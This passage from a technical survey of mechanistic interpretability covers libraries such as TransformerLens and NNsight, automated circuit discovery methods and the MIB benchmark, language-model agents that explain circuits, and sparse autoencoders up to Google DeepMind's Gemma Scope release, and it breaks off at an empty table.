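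The NNsight team also timed activation patching on a batch of 32 sentences from the indirect object task. On Llama 3.1 8B, TransformerLens and NNsight took almost the same time, 0.332 and 0.335 seconds, but TransformerLens took 20.6 seconds to load the model and NNsight took 6.0. The team attributed the slower loading to weight conversion. They described patching times as comparable throughout, although TransformerLens took nearly three times as long on GPT2-XL. For most experiments on one machine, these differences matter less than whether the library supports the model.

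*Pyvene*, by Wu, Geiger and colleagues at Stanford (2024), describes an intervention in a configuration that other people can download along with the model. A configuration might set three dimensions of the layer 0 MLP's output to zero at the third token. Pyvene also supports recurrent networks, which use the same component at every step of a sequence. An ordinary hook on that component would fire at every step, so pyvene counts the steps and intervenes only at the chosen one.

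Pyvene interventions can also include trainable parameters. Wu and colleagues used one to look for a representation of gender in Pythia-6.9B, an open language model, as it completed phrases such as "Sarah walked because she". They trained the intervention to find a direction that would switch the pronoun when they exchanged activations between a sentence with a male name and one with a female name. It succeeded at relatively few sites, while a linear probe, which cannot show whether the model uses what it detects, reached 100% accuracy at almost every site. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that pyvene's flexibility makes it less computationally efficient, and in 2024 they had not yet worked out how to spread its interventions efficiently over several machines.

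Google DeepMind's interpretability team needed different tools because it works in JAX, another system for building neural networks. Its *Mishax* library offers two. The first edits a model's source code as it loads, so that a researcher can insert hooks without keeping a separate copy of the code. The second turns a model run into a loop that lets the researcher read and replace internal values one at a time. The developers warn that careless source editing can make code harder to maintain. Mishax had 134 stars on GitHub in late 2025, though stars are a form of bookmark and only a rough guide to use.

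### How many people use TransformerLens

In 2025, Sheikh Abdur Raheem Ali wrote on the funding site Manifund that more than 500 public code repositories depended on TransformerLens, including projects by Meta, Redwood Research and Apollo Research. He was supporting a funding request, and the count includes abandoned repositories, but it still indicates use well beyond Nanda's circle.

The library's README lists a selection of eight research projects that used it, including the docstring circuit and an early paper on automated circuit discovery. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026), a review of the field, calls TransformerLens a key practical tool for circuit experiments. ARENA, a widely used course of interpretability exercises, also uses the library, and in one chapter students replicate the indirect object study.

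### Errors in copies of models

A rewritten model can differ from the original. In November 2024, TransformerLens' *Releases* reported that several models now behaved more like their Hugging Face versions and that odd outputs from the Bloom family had been fixed. A 2025 release corrected how the library handled position information in Llama models. Such mistakes are hard to notice because the model may still write fluent text while its activations are slightly wrong. A study's description of a circuit could then be accurate for the copy but not for the original.

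Rewriting also caused delays. Going by the release dates on piwheels' *transformer-lens* page, the version that fixed compatibility with Meta's Llama 3.3 70B came out in February 2025, about eleven weeks after the model did.

Using the original code avoids the copying errors but leaves researchers exposed to changes in that code. *nnterp* (Dumas, 2025) reports one such change in version 4.54 of Hugging Face's Transformers library. Layers in Llama and Qwen models had previously returned several items, with the activations first, but now returned only the activations. Code that selected the first item would still run, but it would get the activations for only the first sentence in a batch instead of the whole batch. Dumas says the change caused silent bugs in many interpretability experiments.

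Dumas's library, nnterp, adds standard names on top of NNsight. Whenever it loads a model, it checks, for example, that activations have the expected shape and that interventions affect the output. These checks caught the Transformers change on the first day. Dumas calls them sanity checks and notes that subtler bugs may get through.

### Small models and few maintainers

Nanda presented small models as an advantage of the field, since researchers could solve important problems without much computing power. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues examined 184 interpretability papers and were more critical of the reliance on small models. Of the papers published since February 2023, 60.6% still used models that scored under 40% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam on which guessing gives 25%, although much stronger open models were available by then. The survey, from 2024, does not show how much of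 this was due to the libraries. Large models also take a lot of computing power to run, and it is often sensible to test a new method on a small one. Still, a library that loads GPT-2 small in one line of code gives researchers another reason to choose that model.

The software also depended on very few people. The 2025 request on Manifund was for $10,000 for two months of Meyer's work and $3,000 for Fabian, a contributor he was mentoring. Nanda, no longer closely involved in the library, funded the two months himself. Further donations paid for full-time development through the end of the year. Meyer had to step back, and Jonah Larson, another software engineer, took over as primary maintainer in February 2026.

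### The rebuilt library

The money mainly funded a new design, whose release Larson (2026) announced on 17 April in *TransformerLens 3.0*. The new component, TransformerBridge, runs a model's Hugging Face implementation and uses an adapter to connect its parts to standard hook points. Developers now write an adapter for each architecture instead of reimplementing it, and a test suite compares the outputs with those of the original model.

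Version 2.0 supported roughly two dozen model families. The new version launched with 48 architectures and 9,000 models, up from about 200 models in version 2. The model count overstates the expansion, because one adapter covers every uploaded variant of an architecture. Users still need to check the project's compatibility table to see which models have passed the full tests. Larson is also developing a tool that uses Claude, Anthropic's language model, to draft adapters for new architectures.

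TransformerBridge leaves the weights unchanged unless the user asks for the old processing. An older notebook may therefore produce different activations after an upgrade, even if it runs without an error. At launch, the new design also couldn't split a model across several graphics cards, as the old one could, which limited its use for the large models that the previous version handled poorly.

The older implementation still works in version 3, but its main acceptance tests are switched off because of a fault in the testing system, according to TransformerLens' *Contributing* guide. Developers plan to remove the older implementation in the next major version. They have also shortened `blocks.8.hook_resid_pre` to `blocks.8.hook_in`, keeping the old name as an alias. Larson has said that version 4 may drop such aliases. The names that identify many public SAEs would then have to be translated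 to work in the library they came from.

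## Automated circuit discovery and its benchmark

### The search as an algorithm

Wang and colleagues found their GPT-2 circuit by patching backwards from the output, one group of heads at a time. Arthur Conmy, one of the five authors, later helped automate that search. In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) looked at several hand-made circuits and found that the researchers had all followed the same three steps. They picked a behaviour, with example prompts and a score, and decided how finely to divide the network. Then they patched one connection after another and discarded those that made little difference. The program, ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), automates only the last step. People still have to do the first two and explain what the remaining parts do.

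ACDC treats the model as a computation graph. In the simplest version, the nodes are attention heads and MLP layers, and an edge runs from each node to every later node that reads its output from the residual stream. GPT-2 small has about 32,000 edges at this level of detail. ACDC also needs a corrupted version of each prompt that resembles the original but doesn't call for the behaviour being studied. In one task, for example, GPT-2 completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. The corrupted prompt uses a start year ending in 01, so almost any two-digit ending is valid.

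To remove an edge, ACDC replaces what passes along it with the value from the corrupted prompt. The search runs as follows:

1. Run the model on the corrupted prompts and save the activations.
2. Begin with the complete graph, at the output node.
3. Remove one edge leading into that node, run the original prompts, and compare the predictions with those of the intact model.
4. If the removal makes the predictions worse by less than a threshold $\tau$, leave the edge out for good. Otherwise put it back.
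5. After trying every edge into the node, move to the next node back, and continue to the input.

ACDC normally compares predictions by their KL divergence. If the intact model gives each possible token a probability $p$ and the reduced graph gives it $q$, then

$$D = \sum p \ln\frac{p}{q},$$

which is zero when the two agree exactly and grows as they diverge. ACDC drops an edge if $D_{\text{without edge}} - D_{\text{before}} < \tau$.

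Suppose a model can answer only "Mary" or "John" and has two heads, A and B. Both write to the output, and B also reads from A. On the original prompt B adds 3.4 to the logit difference in favour of Mary, while A's direct contribution subtracts 0.4. The total is 3.0, which makes the probability of "Mary" 95%. B's contribution depends entirely on A, and on the corrupted prompt both heads contribute zero. With $\tau = 0.05$, ACDC makes three tests:

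| Edge removed | Logit difference | Probability of "Mary" | $D$ | Increase in $D$ | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B → output | −0.4 | 40% | 0.703 | 0.703 | Keep |
| A → output | 3.4 | 97% | 0.003 | 0.003 | Remove |
| A → B | 0 | 50% | 0.502 | 0.499 | Keep |

The third test starts from a graph that already lacks the edge from A to the output, so nothing favours either name. The resulting circuit runs from A through B to the output.

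The discarded edge did lower Mary's score, and ACDC would have kept it with $\tau = 0.001$. Similarly, in the real model, ACDC recovered the negative name movers on the indirect object task only at very small thresholds, and not at all when Conmy and colleagues used the logit difference instead of KL divergence. Removing a negative head raises the logit difference, so a search for the highest score would discard it.

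On the task with years, ACDC selected 68 edges, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand. To compare methods over many thresholds, the team used AUC, which is 1 if a method perfectly separates the edges of the hand-made circuit from the rest and about 0.5 if it does no better than chance. With KL divergence, ACDC scored 0.87 on indirect objects, 0.85 on years and 0.98 on docstrings. With each task's own measure, the scores for indirect objects and years fell to 0.59 and 0.46. No setting was best for every task. Replacing activations with zeros instead of corrupted values lowered the indirect object score to 0.54, but let ACDC perfectly recover the circuits of two tiny transformers, on which it had done badly with corrupted values.

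The hand-made circuits are also an imperfect standard for scoring automated methods. Conmy and colleagues warned that they probably contain unnecessary edges and lack some important ones, so a program could score lower for correctly leaving out an edge or including one.

### Attribution patching

ACDC needs a separate run of the model for every edge it tests, which soon becomes too expensive in larger models. Nanda proposed a cheaper approximation, attribution patching, in 2023. It uses the gradient, which measures how much a score $L$ would change if each number in an activation changed slightly. For an edge whose activation is $e_{\text{clean}}$ on the original prompt and $e_{\text{corr}}$ on the corrupted one,

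$$\text{effect of corrupting the edge} \approx (e_{\text{corr}} - e_{\text{clean}})^{\top}\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial e_{\text{clean}}}.$$

PyTorch computes the gradients for all edges in a single backward pass, the same calculation used in training. Two ordinary runs and one backward pass therefore give an estimate for every edge in the model.

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, ranked edges by the size of this estimate and kept the highest. Their method matched the hand-made circuits better than ACDC did on two of three tasks, but the estimates were poor. On the docstring task, they correlated only weakly with the measured effects of patching ($R^2 = 0.27$) and tended to be about twice as large as those effects. A rough ranking was evidently enough to separate most of the important edges from the unimportant ones. The team recommended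 running attribution patching first and then ACDC on the remaining edges.

The errors arise because the formula extends a straight line from a single point on a curve. In the two-head example, let $L$ be the probability of "Mary". At 95%, raising the logit difference further hardly changes the probability, and the slope is only 0.045. Corrupting the edge from B to the output lowers the logit difference by 3.4. The formula therefore predicts that the probability will fall by 0.15, but it actually falls by 0.55.

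Integrated gradients, an older technique for finding which parts of an input matter, reduce this error by averaging the slope over several points between the corrupted and original values. With five evenly spaced points the average slope in the example is 0.142, and the predicted drop is 0.48. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, applied the idea to circuits in a method known as EAP-IG. They blend the token vectors of the two prompts, $z$ and $z'$, in $m$ steps and let the model recalculate everything else. For an edge from node $u$ to node $v$, the score is

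$$(z'_u - z_u)^{\top}\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\frac{\partial L\!\left(z' + \tfrac{k}{m}(z - z')\right)}{\partial z_v}.$$

Five steps were enough in their tests. The blending also makes KL divergence usable. On the original prompt, the intact model's output is compared with itself, so the divergence is at its minimum and its gradient is zero. Plain attribution patching would therefore give every edge a score of zero.

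Across six tasks on GPT-2 small, EAP-IG's circuits were at least as faithful as those from plain attribution patching, and more faithful on many of the tasks. Both methods' circuits overlapped heavily with circuits found by actual patching, and earlier studies had used this overlap to judge success. Hanna and colleagues concluded that measuring overlap cannot replace measuring faithfulness, because a circuit can contain most of the right parts and still fail to reproduce the behaviour.

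Researchers are still trying to make circuit discovery more accurate and reduce the computation it requires. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) proposes a second-order correction to the straight-line estimate. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) presents CircuitLasso, a method that uses no interventions. It records activations over many inputs and uses regression to predict each component's activation from a few earlier ones. The team reports that it matches EAP-IG's accuracy on a set of models with known circuits, in less time. But an edge in such a circuit represents a statistical dependence, and the team does not claim to recover each edge's causal effect.

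### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

By 2025 there were many discovery methods, but most papers tested theirs on one or two tasks with measures of their own choosing. In *MIB*, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark as a common test. It uses four open language models, from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 8B, plus a small transformer trained to contain a known circuit. Two of the four main tasks, indirect objects and two-digit arithmetic, were already familiar to interpretability researchers. The less familiar tasks were simple multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects and school science questions from a standard exam called ARC. Anyone can submit results to two public leaderboards, and a private test set makes it harder to tune a method to the answers.

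The first track asks for circuits. For a circuit $C$ in a model $N$, the benchmark defines faithfulness as

$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)},$$

where $m$ is a logit difference and $\varnothing$ is the model with every edge corrupted. Each method has to supply circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, so nobody can win by choosing a favourable threshold. One measure, CPR, is the area under the curve of $f$ against size and rewards circuits that perform the task well. The other, CMD, is the area between that curve and 1 and rewards circuits that behave like the whole model. A circuit with $f = 1.3$, perhaps because it leaves out the negative heads, gains on the first measure and loses on the second.

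The table shows a selection of CMD scores, for which lower is better:

| Method | Indirect objects, GPT-2 small | Indirect objects, Qwen 2.5 0.5B | Multiple choice, Qwen 2.5 0.5B | ARC (easy), Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Patching every edge | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | Too slow |
| Attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| EAP-IG | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.11 |

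EAP-IG did best on average on both measures, but its advantage over plain attribution patching was large for Qwen on indirect objects and absent in the other three columns. Patching every edge did badly on Qwen, which is surprising because attribution patching only approximates it. Mueller and colleagues suggest that this happened because the procedure is so slow that they had to use fewer examples, and because testing edges one at a time may not predict what happens when many are removed at once.

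The second track is about finding where a model stores a particular variable, such as the carried 1 in an addition. Suppose a researcher claims that certain features hold it. The model is adding 17 and 25, and the researcher replaces those features with their values from 30 + 47, where there is nothing to carry. If the claim is right, the model should now answer 32 instead of 42. The score is the percentage of such swaps that produce the predicted answer.

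For this track, Mueller's team compared several ways of dividing up an activation. Distributed alignment search (DAS) trains new directions to fit the variable. The team also trained a mask to select which neurons to swap, where "neurons" means the individual entries of any activation. They did the same for the latents of publicly released SAEs. As a baseline, they swapped the whole activation.

| Variable and model | DAS | Neurons | SAE latents | Whole activation |
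|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the right answer, ARC (easy), Llama 3.1 8B | 74 | 69 | 55 | 47 |
| Position of the right answer, multiple choice, Gemma 2 2B | 77 | 63 | 51 | 44 |
| Continent of a city, Gemma 2 2B | 75 | 66 | 64 | 48 |
| Carried 1, Llama 3.1 8B | 54 | 47 | 38 | 35 |

These percentages are averages over layers. Neurons beat SAE latents in all 16 combinations of variable and model for which the benchmark gives both figures, although SAEs are meant to find better units than neurons. Every test started from a known variable, so SAEs may still help when nobody knows in advance which one to look for. DAS had an advantage over both because it could fit its directions to the variable being tested. No method did well on the carried 1, and the results for Gemma were at chance. The models may not use such a variable at all.

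Other groups soon improved on the first results. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports on a competition that used the benchmark. In the circuit track, entrants improved their results by combining several methods and by filtering out components whose contributions were unstable. In the other track, entrants made substantial gains by dividing up activations in nonlinear ways.

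### Choices that change the circuit

MIB tests every method with the same prompts, corrupted prompts and measures, so differences in score come from the methods. A researcher studying a new behaviour still has to choose all three, and Mueller and colleagues point out that the corrupted prompt largely defines the task.

Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, kept the task fixed to test how much such choices matter. Their models had to supply the next step of short logical proofs in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Four of the nine tasks needed one rule, such as proving "p and q" from p and q. The other five combined rules, as in proving "(p and q) or r". Because the researchers generated the proofs, they knew which rules each one required. They trained versions of an eight-layer transformer with none, 25%,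 50%, 75% or 90% of the weights held at zero, using three random seeds for each, and extracted three kinds of circuit: a compact circuit that preserved the predictions, one that added the surrounding connections, and one pruned until the loss reached a set limit.

Sheng and Fu then asked whether the ordinary model and the 75% sparse one shared a circuit. When they compared groups of connections, the overlap was low and sometimes close to a random baseline. It was much higher when they compared the ten highest-scoring attention heads, but many heads had tied scores, and the software always broke ties in the same way. When they broke the ties at random, the overlap fell sharply, so much of the apparent agreement had come from the fixed tie-breaking rule.

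Other findings held when the method changed. The ranking of training conditions by circuit size stayed the same when the researchers extracted the compact circuit again, or changed how they represented attention heads in the other two. They also found components that belonged to the circuit for a combined proof but not to the circuits for its separate rules. Disabling these components in a sparse model impaired the combined proofs but had little effect on the simple ones. This intervention is better evidence than any overlap score because it tests a prediction about what the components do.

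Researchers also choose how to ablate, or disable, the parts outside a circuit, which can be given a zero, an average or a corrupted value. In 2024 Miller, Chughtai and Saunders found that faithfulness scores depend on this choice, and that changing it can reverse the ranking of discovery methods. A high score also does not single out one circuit. Sheng and Fu cite recent work in which several structurally different circuits faithfully supported the same task. They also cite a 2025 paper by Méloux and others that treats interpretability as statistical inference, which requires researchers to ask whether the evidence would fit a different explanation equally well.

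### CircuitKIT

The finding about ablation influenced the design of CircuitKIT, a library that Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) describe in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*. Earlier methods came in separate repositories, each with its own file format and fixed choice of ablation, so their results were not comparable. CircuitKIT puts thirteen discovery algorithms, including ACDC and EAP-IG, behind one interface and stores their results in the same format. A user can find and evaluate a circuit in four lines of code.

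The library runs six diagnostics and reports them separately. Seth and colleagues want to know whether a circuit is stable and robust as well as faithful, and a combined score could hide a failure on one of these criteria behind a success on another. Separate results also show when a conclusion about a circuit depends on the form of ablation. The survey by Barez and colleagues similarly proposes five dimensions for evaluating mechanistic claims.

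CircuitKIT can also build the corrupted prompts that most of its algorithms need, which are often the hardest part of studying a new behaviour. It does this from a template and a user's own spreadsheet of questions and answers. This saves a lot of work, but whoever writes the template still decides which behaviour the circuit is meant to explain.

The developers have tested six of the library's 13 algorithms on four families of models, and the other seven only on GPT-2 with the indirect object task. The library depends on version 2 of TransformerLens, and support for version 3 is planned.

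### Agents that explain circuits

Even a perfect discovery method would only list a circuit's components, and researchers still had to work out by hand what each one did. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models could take over this work. They built a benchmark from 84 small transformers that earlier researchers had trained to follow known programs, such as counting or sorting. These programs specify what each of the 163 circuit components should do. They left out the indirect object task because an agent might remember the published answer.

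Their agent, HyVE, studies one component at a time. It writes and runs code to inspect the component's activations, proposes a role for it, and tests the proposal by patching or ablation. If the test goes against the proposal, it tries another. At the end it gives the component one of five labels, describes its role in words, and describes the task of the whole circuit. The team ran HyVE with four different language models. Two of them, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, also graded all the descriptions. The lower grade counted, which limits how much a model could gain by favouring its own work:

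| Measure | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen-3-Coder 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct role labels | 74% | 79% | 76% | 67% |
| Quality of role descriptions, from 0 to 1 | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Correct task descriptions | 63% | 75% | 83% | 25% |
| Code that ran without error | 52% | 93% | 80% | 62% |

The label scores look better than they are, because 72 of the 163 components have the same label and an agent that always chose it would score 44%. The descriptions are a harder test. According to Khan and colleagues, the stronger models usually proposed sensible roles, and most failures came later, from incomplete tests, code that crashed or proposals that the agent left unresolved. GPT-5.4 planned the soundest tests, but nearly half its code failed to run.

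These circuits are also very small, averaging about two components, compared with 26 heads in the GPT-2 circuit. For a more realistic test, Khan's team gave the agent a published circuit that adds three numbers in Llama 3 8B. With Claude, the agent explained eight of the ten components correctly; with GPT-5.4, it explained six correctly and three partly. Because the circuit was already published, the models could have relied on memory as well as on their experiments.

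## Sparse autoencoders and their public releases

Attention heads and MLP layers are large units for describing a circuit. If the superposition hypothesis is right, one head can handle many features, so even a correct list of heads may not show what information passed between them. Researchers use sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to split activations into finer parts. They train an SAE on a trained model's activations without specifying which features to find, then examine what the SAE's units, called latents, respond to.

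### Encoder, decoder and loss

An SAE has two layers. The encoder turns an activation $x$, a list of $n$ numbers, into a longer list $f$ of $M$ latent values. The decoder multiplies each latent's value by a fixed direction $d_i$ and adds up the results to approximate the original activation:

$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{M} f_i\,d_i.$$

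$M$ is the width of the dictionary, which is usually many times larger than $n$. With so many directions, there are many ways to rebuild the same activation, so the training procedure has to favour those that use only a few. Early SAEs did this with the loss

$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_{i} f_i.$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, grows with the total activity of the latents, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. Researchers usually fix the length of each direction at 1, because otherwise training could lower the penalty by shrinking the latent values and lengthening the directions to match.

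For example, take the activation $x = (3, 4)$ and a dictionary of three directions: $d_1 = (1, 0)$, $d_2 = (0, 1)$ and $d_3 = (0.6, 0.8)$. The latent values 3, 4, 0 rebuild $x$ exactly, and so do 0, 0, 5. With $\lambda = 1$, the loss is 7 for the first solution and 5 for the second, so training favours the single direction. Lowering the third latent from 5 to 4.5 reduces the loss further, to 4.75, with an error of 0.25 and a penalty of 4.5. In this effect, called shrinkage, the L1 penalty makes an SAE underestimate how active its latents are without making the solution any sparser.

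Researchers usually report an SAE's width together with its L0 and explained variance. L0 is the average number of non-zero latents per token. In the example, the first solution uses two latents and the second uses one. Explained variance compares the SAE's error with that of always guessing the average activation $\bar{x}$:

$$\text{explained variance} = 1 - \frac{\text{mean of } \lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2}{\text{mean of } \lVert x - \bar{x}\rVert^2}.$$

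If guessing the average gives an error of 10 and the SAE's error is 3, the explained variance is 70%. Researchers also replace $x$ with $\hat{x}$ in the running model and measure how much worse the model predicts text. None of these numbers measures whether a person can understand the latents. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) said that the field had no agreed measure of an SAE's quality, and *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) repeated this.

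The reconstruction error matters when researchers edit a model through its latents. Replacing $x$ with $\hat{x}$ discards whatever the SAE failed to capture, even before anyone changes a latent. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, give a formula that avoids this by adding only the change to the original activation:

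$$x' = x + \sum_i (f'_i - f_i)\,d_i.$$

If the third latent in the example has the shrunken value 4.5, setting it to zero leaves (0.3, 0.4), the part the SAE missed. Using the decoder's output alone would give (0, 0), so any change in behaviour would combine the effect of the edit with the effect of losing the missed part.

### Two papers in autumn 2023

After the toy-model paper of 2022, several groups tried to reverse superposition in real language models. Two of them published at nearly the same time in autumn 2023. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Huben, Cunningham and colleagues, 2024), one of the two papers, appeared at a conference the following year. It started from the problem of polysemantic neurons, and its title gives the main finding.

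The other, Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, October 2023), studied a one-layer transformer whose MLP had 512 neurons. One neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The team trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on 8 billion activations, and examined one with 4,096 latents most closely. They argued that several of its latents had specific meanings and effects that matched no single neuron, and that a typical latent was interpretable. They also published an online display of the latents in 90 dictionaries.

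Bricken's team had first tried to build a model without superposition by forcing its neurons to activate rarely. This failed because training can favour polysemantic neurons even without superposition. Suppose one neuron can only be on or off, and four equally common inputs, A to D, each call for a different next token. If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts A's token perfectly but must split its probability evenly among three tokens for the other inputs, for an average loss of $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.82$. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the model always splits its probability between two tokens, and the loss falls to $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$.

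Mathematicians had developed stronger methods than SAEs for finding such dictionaries, but Bricken and colleagues chose an SAE partly because it could handle billions of examples. They also worried that a stronger method might recover information that the model could not use, whereas an SAE's encoder is about as powerful as one of the model's MLP layers.

Some researchers now question whether neurons need to be replaced with latents. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) argue that MLP neurons are themselves sparse, predictable and possible to describe concisely. Their argument concerns a neuron's role in a computation, so it does not require each neuron to respond to only one kind of text. Nick Cammarata, who led the curve detector study, is a co-author.

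### Larger models in 2024

Anthropic's researchers did not know whether a method that worked on a one-layer model would work on a commercial assistant, which is far more complex. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, May 2024) reported results for Claude 3 Sonnet, then the company's medium-sized commercial model. The researchers trained three SAEs on the residual stream halfway through the model. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active per token, and the SAEs explained at least 65% of the variance.

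Some latents responded to abstract ideas. One responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and many responded to the same concept in several languages. Some also responded to images, although the team had trained the SAEs only on text. Other latents concerned security flaws in code, deception and dangerous content. Templeton and colleagues cautioned against reading much into these latents, because a model can represent the concept of lying without producing lies.

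Making the dictionary wider also produced many latents that did nothing. The team counted a latent as dead if it never fired in a sample of 10 million tokens:

| Width | Dead latents | Approximate number still active |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 million | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4.2 million | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33.6 million | 65% | 11.7 million |

The largest SAE was eight times as wide as the middle one but had only about four times as many working latents. Some latents that the test counted as dead may respond only to very rare subjects.

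Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI extended SAEs to GPT-4 the same year and introduced the TopK design that many later SAEs use. As Lieberum and colleagues point out, work on large models usually covered a single layer, and both companies used proprietary models. Outsiders who read about a latent in Claude 3 Sonnet could not run the model to test a different explanation of it.

### Deciding which latents to use

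An encoder has to decide which latents are active and how strongly. With ReLU and an L1 penalty, the two decisions interfere with each other. In the earlier example, suppose the encoder uses the same three directions as the decoder, so that the activation (3, 4) gives scores of 3, 4 and 5. Only the third latent should be active:

| Encoder | Latent values | Rebuilt activation | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
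| ReLU, no bias | 3, 4, 5 | (6, 8) | 25 |
| ReLU, bias of −4 | 0, 0, 1 | (0.6, 0.8) | 16 |
| TopK, $K = 1$ | 0, 0, 5 | (3, 4) | 0 |
| JumpReLU, threshold 4.5 | 0, 0, 5 | (3, 4) | 0 |

The bias that turns off the two unwanted latents also subtracts 4 from the one that should remain. A trained encoder would do better because its weights need not match the decoder's, but the same conflict would remain.

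Google DeepMind researchers addressed the problem in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024). Their gated SAE uses one calculation to select latents and another to estimate their strength, and applies the L1 penalty only to the first. It needed about half as many active latents as a standard SAE for the same reconstruction quality. The team also rated 342 latents from two language models without knowing which design had produced them, and found the two designs about equally interpretable.

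TopK is simpler. It keeps the $K$ largest latent values for each token and sets the rest to zero, so it needs no L1 penalty and causes no shrinkage. But every token gets the same number of latents, regardless of how much information its activation contains.

JumpReLU gives each latent its own learned threshold $\theta_i$. Values below the threshold become zero, and values above it stay unchanged. The penalty depends on the number of active latents instead of their total size, so it doesn't push their values toward zero. The number of active latents can vary from token to token. Because this number changes in jumps, it has no useful gradient, and training has to approximate one.

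The number of latents allowed per token, $K$ in a TopK SAE, can affect which features the SAE finds. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite an experiment on artificial data built from 128 known features, in which a TopK SAE recovered 98.4% of the features with $K = 20$ but only 23.4% with $K = 50$. These figures do not carry over to language models, where nobody can check the choice of $K$ this way because nobody has a list of the true features.

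### Feature absorption

The preference for fewer latents can also produce misleading latents. Suppose a model represents "animal" as the direction (1, 0), and whatever distinguishes cats from other animals as (0, 1). The activation on the word "cat" is then (1, 1). An SAE with one latent for each direction uses both at strength 1, so the L1 penalty is $2\lambda$. If the cat latent instead points along (0.71, 0.71), it can rebuild the activation at strength 1.41 without the animal latent, and the penalty falls to $1.41\lambda$.

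In feature absorption, a specialised latent fires in place of a more general one on some inputs. For example, a general latent for animals may fire for dogs and horses but not for cats, because a separate cat latent fires instead. A researcher who reads the examples that activate the general latent would reasonably label it "animal" and might use it as a detector, which would miss every cat. Lamsiyah and colleagues warn that an inactive latent does not show that the information is absent.

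The earlier example, (3, 4), involved the same trade-off. Using one direction instead of two was correct if the model had a single feature at (0.6, 0.8), but wrong if it had two separate features that happened to occur together. The loss is the same in both cases. McDougall and colleagues list as an open question whether SAEs combine separate features in this way for real models, as they do for toy models.

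Making the dictionary wider can also cause feature splitting, in which several narrow latents replace a broad one. A small SAE might have one latent for animals, while a larger one has separate latents for cats, dogs and horses. Splitting doesn't necessarily lose information, but the number of latents for a concept then depends partly on the width a researcher chose.

Matryoshka SAEs, named after Russian nesting dolls, aim to preserve the general latents. The training procedure asks the first part of the dictionary to reconstruct the activation by itself, then a larger part that includes the first, and so on up to the full width. It adds up the errors:

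$$L = \sum_{m} \lVert x - \hat{x}_{1:m} \rVert^2 + \text{sparsity penalty},$$

where $\hat{x}_{1:m}$ uses only the first $m$ latents. In the cat example, suppose the smallest dictionary contains only the animal latent. If that latent stays off for "cat", the small dictionary's squared error is 2, but if it fires at strength 1, the error is 1. Training now has a reason to keep it active for cats. How far this helps depends on the sizes of the nested dictionaries and on the sparsity penalty, which still favours absorption.

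### Gemma Scope

On 31 July 2024, less than ten months after *Towards Monosemanticity*, Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a suite of JumpReLU SAEs for its open Gemma 2 language models. Anyone could run the models and use the SAEs on their activations. For the 2- and 9-billion-parameter models, the suite covers the attention output, MLP output and residual stream in every layer. For the 27-billion-parameter model, it covers the residual stream in three layers.

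The main release has more than 400 SAEs with over 30 million latents in total, many of which probably overlap. Counting versions with different L0s, there are more than 2,000 SAEs. Their widths range from about 16,000 to a million latents. The team wanted SAEs for every layer because they hoped users would trace circuits through a whole model, which requires latents at each step.

According to Google DeepMind's 2024 announcement, training *Gemma Scope* took about 15% of the computing power used to train Gemma 2 9B. Lieberum's team also put it at over 20% of the computing power used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model from 2020. They saved about 20 pebibytes of activations to disk. A single site in one layer of the 9B model took about 100 tebibytes, or roughly a hundred thousand gigabytes, for 8 billion tokens. They estimated that storing activations for 10 to 100 days typically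 cost at most a tenth as much as regenerating them once, so saving them was cheaper than running the model again for every new SAE.

Few university groups could have afforded this. The SAEs have a Creative Commons Attribution 4.0 licence, which lets anyone copy and adapt them if they give credit. The Gemma 2 models have a separate licence.

### Later suites

Suites for other model families followed. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares several of these suites, and the table draws on it and on the developers' own papers. Some suites include transcoders, which are sparse replacements for MLP layers.

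| Suite | Models | What it covers | Training text |
|---|---|---|---|
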